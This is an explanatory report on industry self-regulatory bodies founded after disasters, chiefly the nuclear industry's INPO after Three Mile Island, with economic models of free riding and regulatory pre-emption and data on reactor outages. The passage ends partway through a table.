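# Industry self-regulatory bodies founded after disasters: nuclear power, chemicals, offshore oil and AI

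## Why competitors agree to police one another

Industry self-regulation means rules that companies set for themselves through a shared body, with or without penalties. Several of the best-known bodies were founded after disasters. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, and operators abroad set up counterparts after Chernobyl and Fukushima. Chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. Their American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council (ACC), runs the programme in the United States. Oil companies created the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 and placed it inside their own trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API). AI developers have also formed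 bodies, and in 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

All of these cases raise the question of when an industry's own oversight makes it safer and when it mainly keeps government out. The question is hard partly because a single body can do both.

### From a code to a regulator

Self-regulatory bodies differ most in what happens to a member that ignores the rules. At the weak end is a voluntary code, which a company signs and then reports on for itself. A trade association can go a little further and make the code a condition of membership. Responsible Care began this way, with no effective outside inspection and no means of punishing a company that fell short, as Andrew King, a business scholar, recounts in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

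Stronger schemes require inspections. In peer evaluation, the inspectors come from the industry, either on loan from other companies or on the staff of the shared body. In third-party certification, the auditor is independent of both the company and its trade association. The strongest form is the self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that has binding powers over its members and is supervised by a government agency. The usual example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

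Any of these arrangements may also be backed by a public regulator that can punish or shut down a company that ignores the industry body. King considers some outside force of this kind nearly essential because associations have so little power of their own.

### Shared reputation and the threat of law

Competing companies cooperate on safety mainly because an accident at one harms the rest and a bad collective record makes legislation more likely.

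Damage spreads from one company to the rest because outsiders seldom know which companies are careful. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argues that if activists and customers could measure each company's record, they would punish only the dirty ones. A careful company could then clean up and be rewarded without joining a self-regulatory body. In practice, good measures are few and hard to compare, so protesters tend to target large, visible companies, and legislators write rules for everyone. A careful company gains little by publishing its own figures when nobody can compare them with its rivals', and doing so may give critics more to work with. The industry's reputation is therefore a commons, like a fishery, that every company draws on and any company can spoil.

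Share prices suggest that investors also expect one company's accident to hurt its competitors. King and Michael Barnett found that when one chemical company had an accident, the shares of others with related operations fell in the following days, according to the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. American nuclear utilities have an even more direct interest in one another's conduct, because they share liability for a serious accident.

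The threat of law is a simpler motive, because an industry that persuades legislators it can police itself may escape a costlier rule. The ACC gave this as one of its reasons for Responsible Care, and argued that companies could cut pollution on their own at less cost to themselves and society than if government forced them to. Industry action that prevents, delays or softens government rules is called pre-emption of rules. It need not harm the public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer law, has argued that self-regulation saves scarce public resources and can get companies to comply quickly because they value their reputations.

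### Why a scheme needs penalties

Neither motive guarantees that a company will do its share. Suppose ten identical firms face a 40% chance of a rule that would cost each firm 100, so each expects to lose 40. If each spends 15 on safety, the chance falls to 10%. Each firm's expected cost is then 25, made up of the 15 it spends and an expected loss of 10 from the rule, so every firm is 15 better off.

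Suppose also that each firm's spending accounts for a tenth of the 30-point fall. A firm that shirks while the other nine pay saves 15 but raises the chance of the rule by 3 points, an expected cost of only 3. Its expected costs are as follows.

| | It pays for safety | It shirks |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine pay | 25 | 13 |
| The other nine shirk | 52 | 40 |

The firm is 12 better off if it shirks, whatever the others do. This is free riding, in which a firm benefits from the industry's better reputation without paying for the safety work that earns it. If all ten firms shirk for this reason, each ends up at 40, where it started. A penalty of more than 12 would make shirking the worse choice.

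Some schemes might survive without an enforcer. A giant for which the rule would cost 600 loses 18 by shirking and saves only 15, so it pays even if its smaller rivals do not. Lenox reports something like this in Responsible Care, where the companies that stayed out tended to be small or to make few chemicals, and enough of the others carried on without them. Firms also have a selfish reason to pay if legislators will hold off only when every firm has joined. A single shirker would then bring back all 30 points of risk, and would lose 30 to save 15. But a firm that expects even one other to shirk has a selfish reason to shirk too.

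Trade associations find it hard to impose penalties when they are necessary. New England lobster fishers cut the buoys off the traps of a neighbour who overfishes, but companies cannot destroy a competitor's property. Antitrust law also forbids them to boycott it together, and even a system of fines may worry the competition authorities. A member that dislikes its punishment can also resign. Some sociologists expect shame and shared professional norms to keep members in line instead, but Lenox doubts that they did so among American chemical companies in the early 1990s.

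Schemes with weak checks also tend to attract the companies that most need their good name, a problem called adverse selection. Membership reassures customers and helps a company show in court that it took reasonable care. These private benefits are worth most to a company with a poor record, and Lenox's studies with King found that Responsible Care drew in dirtier firms on the whole. Any member may also relax after joining, since membership protects it whether or not it keeps spending, an effect economists call moral hazard.

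### When pre-emption can leave the public better off

The public does not necessarily lose when a scheme holds together and heads off a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) show this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a draft of an article that the *Journal of Law and Economics* published in 2000.

The model is a game in three stages. Companies first decide how much pollution to remove voluntarily, which may be none. Consumers see what the companies have done and decide whether to fight for a law. Fighting is expensive, because consumers must inform themselves, organise and lobby while the companies lobby against them, and the strictness of the law depends on how much each side spends. Finally, the companies compete in the market under whatever voluntary and compulsory limits result.

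Companies anticipate that consumers may campaign for a law to cut pollution. Consumers prefer a voluntary cut to an equal one they must campaign for, so companies can offer somewhat less than a law would require and still dissuade them from campaigning. If organising is very difficult for consumers, companies face no threat and do nothing. As organising becomes easier, companies must offer larger cuts, which may eventually cost them more than a political fight would. They then stop trying to prevent a campaign and leave the outcome to the legislature.

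Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, give a simpler version that is easy to work through. An environmental group values a cut in pollution of size *z* at *z*, and the cut costs the industry *z*². If the group campaigns, at a cost *k*, the regulator proposes a compulsory cut *M* of ½, and the proposal passes with probability *p*. When the industry has already made a voluntary cut *V*, a campaign gains the group *p*(*M* − *V*) on average. The group stays at home if that is no more than *k*, so the smallest cut that will keep it there is

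*V* = *M* − *k*/*p*.

Suppose the bill has an even chance of passing (*p* = 0.5) and the campaign costs the group 0.1. To deter the campaign, the industry must cut 0.3 at a cost of 0.09, which is less than the expected cost of 0.125 if it did nothing. The group also gains, because it gets 0.3 without campaigning, whereas a campaign against an idle industry would bring it 0.15 (0.25 minus the 0.1 spent).

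If the cost of campaigning is halved to 0.05, the industry would have to cut 0.4 to keep the group from campaigning. That would cost 0.16, more than the 0.125 it expects to lose by waiting, so it waits. The group campaigns and can expect 0.20, down from 0.3, and the industry is worse off too. Maxwell and colleagues reach the same odd result in their fuller model. They therefore question public funding for consumer groups' lobbying and favour an antitrust policy that lets companies agree on voluntary cuts. Companies acting separately can still pre-empt a law in some cases, when each sees that its own contribution will be decisive, but free riding makes such cases fewer.

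Voluntary action does not always increase as a law becomes more likely, either. In Lyon and Maxwell's version, with campaigning at 0.05, the industry acts when the bill has a 15% chance of passing, because a small gesture is enough. It does nothing at 50%, then acts again at 90%, because it will almost certainly have to pay anyway. This contradicts the common advice that only a strong and credible threat will move an industry.

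### What the result assumes, and how it fared on toxic chemicals

The public's gain depends on conditions that real schemes may not meet. Maxwell and colleagues assume that the voluntary cut in pollution is binding, as if the companies had built it into their plants, that it costs the same as a compulsory one, and that consumers can see it. They also assume that spending by one side has little effect on how much an extra dollar achieves for the other. Under these conditions, a voluntary cut reduces the compulsory cut that a fight would produce by less than its own size, so the total cut after a fight would be larger than it would have been without the voluntary one. If consumers still choose not to fight, they must prefer the voluntary cut alone.

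"Better off" here also means only that consumers do better than they would have after paying for a fight over regulation. Maxwell and colleagues find that lobbying produces weaker limits than would be best for society, and that pre-emption may leave pollution even further from that ideal. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, find that self-regulation saves administrative expense but causes delay. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, find that whether self-regulation is beneficial depends on which policy instruments the regulator has. Denicolò (2008) argues that companies that exceed the legal standard sometimes bring on the regulation their industry hoped to avoid, because they show the government that stricter rules are practicable. Some companies, including DuPont, have openly asked for such rules.

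Maxwell and colleagues also tested their theory's prediction that a greater threat of law leads companies to pollute less. They chose 17 toxic chemicals that, by their account, no rule then limited. From 1987 a federal law made factories report their releases, and by 1992 releases of the 17 had fallen by 40%. The 1998 draft compares American states over those years, relating releases per dollar of goods shipped by seven polluting industries to the share of residents who belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two environmental groups. They used membership as a measure of the threat of law because members care about pollution and have already organised. Pollution might itself affect who joins, or who chooses to live in a state, so they replaced actual membership with a figure predicted from education, voting and other traits. States with higher predicted membership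 had lower releases per dollar, and the relationship was statistically strong.

That result fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Environmentalists can sue and boycott as well as lobby, and a state with a well-educated population may enforce its existing laws more strictly. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also publicly asked companies to cut these same 17 chemicals. Releases of them fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, against 22% for the other chemicals on the register, and companies may have been responding to that request rather than to fear of a future law. The test also did not involve an industry body or show that any law failed to pass because companies had cleaned up.

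### When the public cannot see what companies do

The assumption about what consumers can see is the most doubtful. If consumers cannot tell a real cut from an advertised one, companies need only pay for the advertisement. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) therefore limits the benefits of pre-emption to cases where the effort is genuine. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models a company that can publish its good news and withhold the bad, at the risk that an activist will audit and punish it. In the model, more pressure from activists discourages this selective disclosure, but it also leads some companies to disclose less overall.

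Companies regulate themselves jointly because outsiders cannot tell them apart, but for the same reason outsiders can mistake an ineffective scheme for a good one. King found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one chemical company did much less harm to the share prices of others, even though his other work found no improvement among members. He worries that such programmes may earn "undue credence". But investors may not have been fooled, because they care about a company's future costs, and a programme that made new laws less likely would support share prices whether or not it made plants safer.

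Even people who know how little a voluntary scheme requires may accept it in place of regulation. In experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked voters, environmental activists and government officials how strongly they supported strict measures, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary scheme and asked again. Companies in the scheme promised either 70% or 30% recycled content, and either all companies or only half took part. Modest schemes lowered support for regulation in all three groups, most of all when every company joined.

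Malhotra (2019) reports simulations from this work. With no self-regulation, the side in favour of regulation won in 68% of cases. A scheme that covered the whole industry reduced this to 4% if it was demanding and 16% if it was undemanding, so most of the political benefit came from getting everybody to sign. The results reflect opinions about hypothetical schemes, with no rival campaign to point out the weaknesses, so they probably overstate what a real industry could achieve. They do suggest why trade associations work so hard for full membership, and why they may be tempted to lower the standard to get it.

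### The trouble with measuring safety

The obvious way to test whether these schemes make companies safer is to compare members with non-members, but the two groups differ before anyone joins. If members pollute more, the scheme may have failed, or it may have attracted dirty companies that are now improving, which is a form of adverse selection. If careful companies join first, the comparison makes the scheme look more effective than it is. Better studies measure how each company changes after joining and compare that with the change at similar companies outside the scheme. They still have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and they have no outside companies to use for comparison in an industry where every company belongs, as in American nuclear power.

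Comparing an industry with its own past is no easier. The disaster that leads companies to found a body usually also leads government to tighten its rules at about the same time, and frightened managers would have spent more on safety even without the body. Safety also tends to improve after an exceptionally bad year, whatever the body does.

Major accidents are too rare for their number to show quickly whether a self-regulatory body is working. If an industry averages one catastrophe every 20 years, it has about a 37% chance of going 20 years without one even if its new body achieves nothing. If the body halves the risk, that chance rises to about 61%. Without any reduction in risk, the chance of a clean record would fall to around 5% after about 60 years, and only then would luck become an implausible explanation.

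Researchers therefore turn to more common events and measures, such as emergency shutdowns, injuries, toxic releases and inspection findings. These can show whether day-to-day operations have improved, but they may not track the risk of catastrophe, since a plant can have few minor injuries and still neglect a critical valve. The companies or their self-regulatory body often supply the figures.

Pre-emption is even harder to establish because it requires a judgment about a law that does not exist. The best evidence usually comes from documents that show whether a bill was under consideration when the industry announced its scheme, what companies told legislators about it, and whether the regulator then dropped a proposal or wrote the industry's standard into its own rules.

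## How the US nuclear industry built INPO after Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off the rising pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A gauge misled the operators into thinking that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025).

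President Jimmy Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission, led by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) found that equipment failures began the accident and that the operators' mistakes made a minor incident serious. It put much of the blame on their training. All four men in the control room held licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, but their training had helped to make matters worse, as TMIA, a local watchdog group, recounts in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*. A utility could obey the NRC's rules and still leave its staff unprepared. The training programme had met the agency's standards, which the commission called "shallow", as Time reported in *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*.

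The industry had also missed a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also cut back the emergency water too soon, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to alert its other customers, but no alert reached Three Mile Island. None of the manufacturer, the utilities or the NRC had a reliable way to warn other plants about a near miss at one of them.

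The commission wanted stricter regulation but did not think regulation would be enough. It also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

### The founding

Utility executives were already planning a body to do this when the commission reported. John Selby, who ran the Michigan utility Consumers Power, described its origins in a late 1979 talk, *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, in which he said nuclear power was "on trial, probably for its life". In April 1979 the utilities' trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, set up a committee of eight senior executives to direct the industry's response. A second committee, under the Atomic Industrial Forum, an association that promoted nuclear power, proposed an institute to raise the quality of plant operation. William Lee of Duke Power and A. J. Pfister of Salt River Project led the group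 that designed it.

INPO began in December 1979, with headquarters in Atlanta. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. The founders planned a staff of about 200. They wanted INPO to set benchmarks, evaluate plants against them and accredit training, but leave each owner to run its own plant.

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, gives the most detailed public account of how INPO works. The commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. By then INPO had about 400 employees, including some 60 on long-term loan from utilities. It matched the industry's salaries, which few government agencies can do, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

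Utilities pay for INPO according to how many reactors they own. The 2010 budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, or a little under $1 million a reactor. Senior industry executives, mostly chief executives, sit on the board that approves the budget, and INPO's president answers to that board. The companies that INPO judges therefore both fund and govern it, but it keeps some independence. In *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011), former utility executive Mike Wallace notes that the industry helps develop standards but INPO makes the final decision, and that INPO does not advocate for nuclear power.

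Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to Wallace, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

### Inside a plant evaluation

INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months in 1991 and every 24 months by 2010. An evaluation takes five or six weeks, and the team spends two of them at the plant.

The team usually has about 20 members. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, and another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest come from other utilities for that one visit, and none may work for the company that owns the plant. The visitors bring recent experience of the same jobs and take home ideas for their own plants.

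Before the visit, the team spends two weeks analysing data from the plant. It then compares the plant with INPO's written performance objectives and criteria. These are broader than the NRC's rules and set a higher standard, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. They state the results INPO expects but let each utility decide how to achieve them.

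At the plant, the team looks at operations, maintenance, engineering and issues that span departments, such as how staff find and correct their own mistakes. Evaluators watch control-room crews handle emergencies in a simulator. If the timing allows, the team also watches a reactor start up or shut down. INPO avoids checklists because it does not want managers to focus on merely completing them.

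INPO briefs the utility's chief executive and the managers responsible for the plant. Back in Atlanta, the team spends a week reviewing its findings and writing the report, and perhaps another week going over it with INPO's president. The report sets out the plant's strengths and areas for improvement. The plant must reply with the actions it plans to take. INPO follows weak plants more closely and may arrange help from other utilities.

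INPO also grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010 about 40% of plants had a 1, between 40% and 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. A 3 therefore put a plant near the bottom of the industry, even though it is the middle of the scale. A 5 indicates serious operational problems and leads to a shutdown. INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s.

The grades matter most at INPO's annual conference for chief executives, usually held in November. The president takes the heads of the utilities (26 in 2010) into a private room and tells them the grade of every site. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the grade on the spot, and those with weak plants usually describe what they are doing to improve them. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the session as a forced ranking from best to worst. At the dinner that follows, INPO congratulates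 by name only the plants with a 1, an honour that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

### Training and incident reports

Two other programmes deal directly with the failures that the Kemeny Commission found. Under the first, INPO decides what education and training plant staff need and accredits the utilities' training programmes. The oil spill commission reported that each training programme was evaluated every 24 months. Plant evaluations add a practical test, since a crew's poor performance in the simulator may reveal a weakness that course records would not.

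The NRC has come to rely on this work. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, says in Francisco Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) that the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO.

The second programme is the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN). Utilities report equipment failures and operating errors, and INPO's analysts pick out those that could happen elsewhere and send reports to the whole industry. In February 1990, for example, INPO warned its members about a type of relief valve that had opened too early at several plants because of wrong settings. Another report described a loss of outside power at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina. Poor drainage had caused an electrical fault there, and a maintenance crew trying to trace it put a cable in the wrong place and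 knocked out two pumps. Neither event was a disaster, but minor events can precede a serious accident, as the one at Davis-Besse did before Three Mile Island.

### Why utilities do what INPO asks

INPO cannot fine a utility or take away its licence. The ranking is its most visible source of influence, because executives must account for a bad plant to their peers, whose opinion they probably value most. Those peers also have a practical reason to listen, since they may need to lend staff to the troubled plant.

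If a plant's managers do not respond, INPO can take its concerns to their superiors. Wallace says this can go as far as the company's board of directors and end in a change of leadership. The most famous case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where several executives lost their jobs in 1988. Even a board that does not understand a dispute about maintenance will understand that the rest of the industry thinks its managers are failing.

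Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to cooperate with INPO. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring plant owners to insure against the cost of stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. They must now carry at least $1.06 billion of this cover at each site, and the only company that sells it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly. NEIL requires its customers to be active members of INPO or to show how they will obtain equivalent oversight. By 2011 no utility had taken the second route, and the oil spill commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly consider withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO. Membership is voluntary in law, but a utility that gave it up might lose the insurance it needs to operate. Selby said in 1979 that the founders expected to make participation a condition of insurance.

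NEIL also charges lower premiums for plants with top INPO grades. This rewards a utility for improving its own plant, which shared reputation alone does not do.

The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law, also makes the companies share the cost of one another's accidents. It covers harm to the public, which NEIL's policies do not, and caps what the industry must pay. Each site carries $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every owner of a large reactor in the country must contribute, however well it runs its own plants. This contribution is called a retrospective premium because owners pay it only after an accident.

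The maximum is currently about $158 million for each reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total available for one accident is

$500 million + (95 × $158 million) ≈ $15.5 billion.

A 5% surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor and the total to about $16.3 billion. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. A company with 20 reactors could therefore owe about $3.2 billion before the surcharge, spread over at least seven years, for an accident at a competitor's plant.

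That is a strong reason to care how competitors run their plants, but its effect on daily conduct is hard to judge. No American accident has cost more than the first layer of insurance covers, so owners have never paid a retrospective premium. The cap may also weaken the incentive to be careful. Critics of the act consider it an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of the worst accidents. Press estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service put damage to the public from the Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $90 billion. The American industry's liability for a similar accident, with three reactors releasing radiation, would stop at $47.8 billion.

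The NRC supports INPO with its power to fine utilities and shut down plants. Its fines were small in 1979, when the most it could propose against the operator of Three Mile Island was $155,000. A shutdown order is much more serious, because the plant earns nothing while its costs continue. A utility that resists INPO knows that INPO reports serious problems at plants to the NRC.

### Rees and the hostages

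Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the best-known explanation of why INPO gained this influence. Officials told Rees that the industry was fragmented before 1979, with each utility behaving like an "island unto itself". Three Mile Island convinced them that a disaster at any one plant could end the whole industry, so each utility had reason to help prevent the others' mistakes.

Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation" and divides it into an industrial morality and the communal pressure that supports it. The morality is a shared understanding of what a responsible operator, supervisor or chief executive does. INPO's standards describe these roles, so a manager who falls short of them has failed at the job even if he has broken no rule. The pressure comes from other members of the community, above all at the chief executives' conference. Training and the study of past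 incidents make responsible conduct routine.

This helps to explain why nuclear companies assist their competitors, which would be odd in most industries. In 2006 the River Bend plant in Louisiana, owned by Entergy, had repeated problems that forced it to reduce power or shut down. One of its operators had met an engineering manager from Exelon, a competitor, at an industry committee and asked him for help. The manager spent a week at River Bend with his superiors' full support, and the plant adopted his suggestions.

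But a shared danger does not by itself stop free riding. The ranking and the insurance premiums matter because they penalize a company for its own neglect. The NRC does too, and Rees regarded it as a threat that INPO needed in the background. These pressures have operated together for most of INPO's history, so it is hard to say how much the ranking could achieve alone.

The American nuclear industry was also unusually suited to such a community. In 2010 it had 26 utilities, so their executives could all fit into one room. It had 66 fixed sites and used only a few reactor designs, so an evaluator from one plant could understand what he saw at another.

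Camacho reported that only one of nine companies in a federal programme to build advanced reactors quickly had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Oklo, hoped to join. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, which is developing very small reactors, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework before the NRC had settled how it would oversee such reactors. More companies may still join, since INPO had agreements or early talks with a dozen other developers and most of the start-ups are years from selling electricity.

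Still, the new companies have weaker ties to the old ones. Price-Anderson's retrospective premium applies only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts, so the owner of a smaller one would owe nothing for an accident elsewhere. But an accident at a small reactor could damage public confidence in the large ones. The established utilities might therefore depend more on the start-ups' safety than the start-ups depend on theirs.

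### How INPO and the NRC divide the work

The NRC writes binding rules, issues licences, inspects plants for compliance and punishes violations. INPO has no legal authority and encourages utilities to do better than the rules require. Memorandums of agreement, which are not legally binding, govern how the two bodies deal with each other. The NRC may review INPO's work, and the two meet regularly to exchange information. INPO may not use those meetings to advise the NRC on policy, and the agreement requires the minutes to be public.

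In 1990 two members of Congress, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, asked GAO to examine whether the NRC was leaving its own work to INPO. A House subcommittee had already complained that the NRC granted the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without reading certain INPO reports on the plant's safety. The NRC replied that utilities had to report serious problems to it anyway, but in August 1990 it ordered its resident inspectors, who work permanently at the plants, to read every INPO evaluation. They must check that the evaluation broadly agrees with the NRC's own findings and that the utility has reported any serious problem. They may not keep a copy or base regulatory action on the evaluation.

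This arrangement protects INPO's confidentiality and keeps its judgments separate from the NRC's. The NRC may know what INPO found, but it must establish the facts for itself before it acts.

In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but it did find an earlier case of substitution. From 1979 to 1981 the NRC had increased visits by special teams that examined how plants were managed, from three a year to ten. INPO then began similar evaluations, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive, and in 1982 the NRC cut its own to between three and six. These were few compared with the NRC's roughly 6,000 annual inspections, but they had served partly as a check on INPO.

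The NRC later dropped these visits, though not because of INPO. One of the teams had inspected Davis-Besse in the summer of 1984 and missed the potential for the equipment failures that later disabled the plant's feedwater system. The NRC concluded that it should examine equipment as well as management. INPO could make the same mistake, since a good review of how people run a plant may still miss defective equipment.

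Whether INPO's inspections could replace some of the NRC's is again in question. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also defended plans to cut the NRC's inspections, saying the industry's own safety culture is very strong. If INPO inspects more thoroughly, some of the NRC's visits may add little. But the NRC, unlike INPO, can compel a utility to act, and it publishes far more of its findings.

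### The dispute over secrecy

INPO does not publish its plant evaluations, grades or incident reports. An evaluation lists the ways a plant falls short of excellence, and INPO officials told GAO that the public might mistake these for breaches of safety rules. They also said that plant staff would speak less openly if their words could end up in a newspaper. A utility that feared for its reputation and finances would become defensive, they said, and might aim only to meet the legal minimum. They added that utilities would begin to see INPO as another regulator and treat it as one.

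These arguments are plausible, especially for the grades. A plant graded 3 may comply with every NRC rule, but the grade would probably not reassure people living nearby. Secrecy also helps preserve the common interest that Rees describes. If the grades were public, the owner of an excellent plant could advertise its higher grade and might care less about the industry's weakest member. However, nobody has tested how much publicity would reduce candour, because INPO has never worked in public.

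GAO was more concerned that the public was losing information. When INPO had already warned the industry about a problem, the NRC sometimes decided not to issue its own notice. This happened about 12 times in two years, during which the NRC issued some 180 notices. The relief valves and the power loss at Brunswick were two of these cases. Plant operators received the warning either way, but an NRC notice would have been public and INPO's report was not. Much of the information about each event was still available, because utilities must file public reports with the NRC, but people could not learn that the NRC thought the same thing might happen at other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

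Secrecy also makes INPO harder to hold to account. A plant's insurer can find out its grade, but people who live nearby cannot. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Outsiders cannot settle either point without seeing the evaluations.

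The Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group that used lawyers from Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, took the dispute to court. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission letter (1982) shows that the group was already seeking INPO's incident reports by then. INPO had given such reports to the NRC on condition that the agency did not release them without INPO's consent. Critical Mass sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to see government records unless an exemption applies. The NRC relied on Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information.

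A district court ruled for the NRC, but an appeals court sent the case back in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court. In 1990, after years of litigation, the district judge ruled for the NRC again, finding that the agency would be less effective if it could not keep its promise to INPO.

On 21 August 1992 the full appeals court for the District of Columbia also sided with the NRC, and it changed the test for withholding commercial or financial information given to the government voluntarily. Under its earlier test, courts asked whether disclosure would make such information harder for the government to obtain or would seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. Under the new test, the government may withhold the information if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public, according to ELR's summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).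 INPO had supplied its reports voluntarily and did not publish them, so they were exempt from disclosure.

The decision let INPO share reports with the NRC without having to prove each time that publishing them would do harm. But the court's rule also allows a company to keep information secret largely because it has always done so. The court was interpreting a disclosure law and did not decide whether secrecy makes nuclear plants safer.

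The case concerned incident reports that the NRC held. Plant evaluations are even harder to obtain, because the Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency has, and the inspectors who read the evaluations may not take them away. Anyone outside the industry who wants to judge INPO's work must therefore rely mainly on other evidence.

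## What INPO's record shows

The public evidence about INPO's effect is mainly statistics on how American reactors ran before and after 1979, and documents that came out after serious failures at the Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse plants.

The United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO was founded, as Camacho notes, but this is weak evidence in INPO's favour by itself. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) reports that in 1986 the NRC put the chance of a severe or catastrophic accident at an American reactor over the next 20 years at 12%. If that risk had never changed, the chance of going 40 years without such an accident would have been about 77%, so more frequent events are a better guide to INPO's effect.

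### Fewer emergency shutdowns, but not more running time

A scram is the rapid, usually automatic insertion of control rods into a reactor's core to stop the nuclear reaction. American plants averaged 7.4 unplanned automatic scrams in 1980 and 1.6 in 1990, a fall of 78%. Rust and Rothwell take these figures from the National Research Council.

Scrams matter because a sudden stop at high power puts extreme heat and mechanical stress on equipment, which may cause a second failure. Each scram also depends on safety systems that have some chance of failing. Operators who see scrams often may start to treat them as routine and stop following emergency procedures.

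Still, a plant with few shutdowns is not necessarily safe. Three Mile Island's Unit 1, the twin of the Unit 2 reactor that melted, had the lowest risk of an unplanned outage among 47 American plants in the years before the accident. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) points out that Unit 1 had the same valve flaw as Unit 2.

The plants also ran for less of the year, at least at first. Rust and Rothwell found that forced outages became rarer after the accident but lasted longer, so plants lost a larger share of their time to them. Refuelling also took longer, partly because the NRC required more maintenance and testing. Judging by the number and average length of operating spells in David and colleagues' data, the 47 plants ran about 75% of the time in 1976–79 and about 67% in 1986–91.

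Longer outages may mean that crews repaired faults properly instead of patching them, or that the faults were worse. Rust and Rothwell therefore warn that proving stricter regulation made plants safer may not be simple.

### A closer look at unplanned outages

Simple counts of shutdowns can mislead. A plant that stays closed all year has no scrams, and a plant that has just restarted after long repairs is more likely than usual to stop again. To account for this, David and colleagues used a hazard model, which medical researchers also use to study how long patients survive.

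A hazard is the chance that something that has lasted until now will end in the next moment. Here it is the chance that a reactor that has run for, say, 30 days will have an unplanned outage on the next. This chance is high just after a restart, falls quickly, stays fairly steady and then rises again in long runs. The model can be written as

hazard = *λ*₀(*t*) × exp(*α* + *xβ*),

where *t* is the time since the restart and *λ*₀ is a curve that all the plants share. The term *α* raises or lowers the curve for a particular plant in a particular period, and comparing its values shows whether the plant improved. The term *xβ* adjusts for the time since the last refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the plant was in its first year. If a planned outage ends a run, the model counts the run as one that would have lasted at least that long.

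The data cover 5,349 operating spells at 47 plants that were in commercial operation before 1976. David and colleagues divided the years from 1976 to 1991 into three periods.

| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating spells | 1,967 | 2,081 | 1,301 |
| Average length of a spell, in days | 26.1 | 32.9 | 53.3 |
| Share of outages that began with operator error | 9.9% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
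| Average risk of an unplanned outage (1976–79 = 1) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

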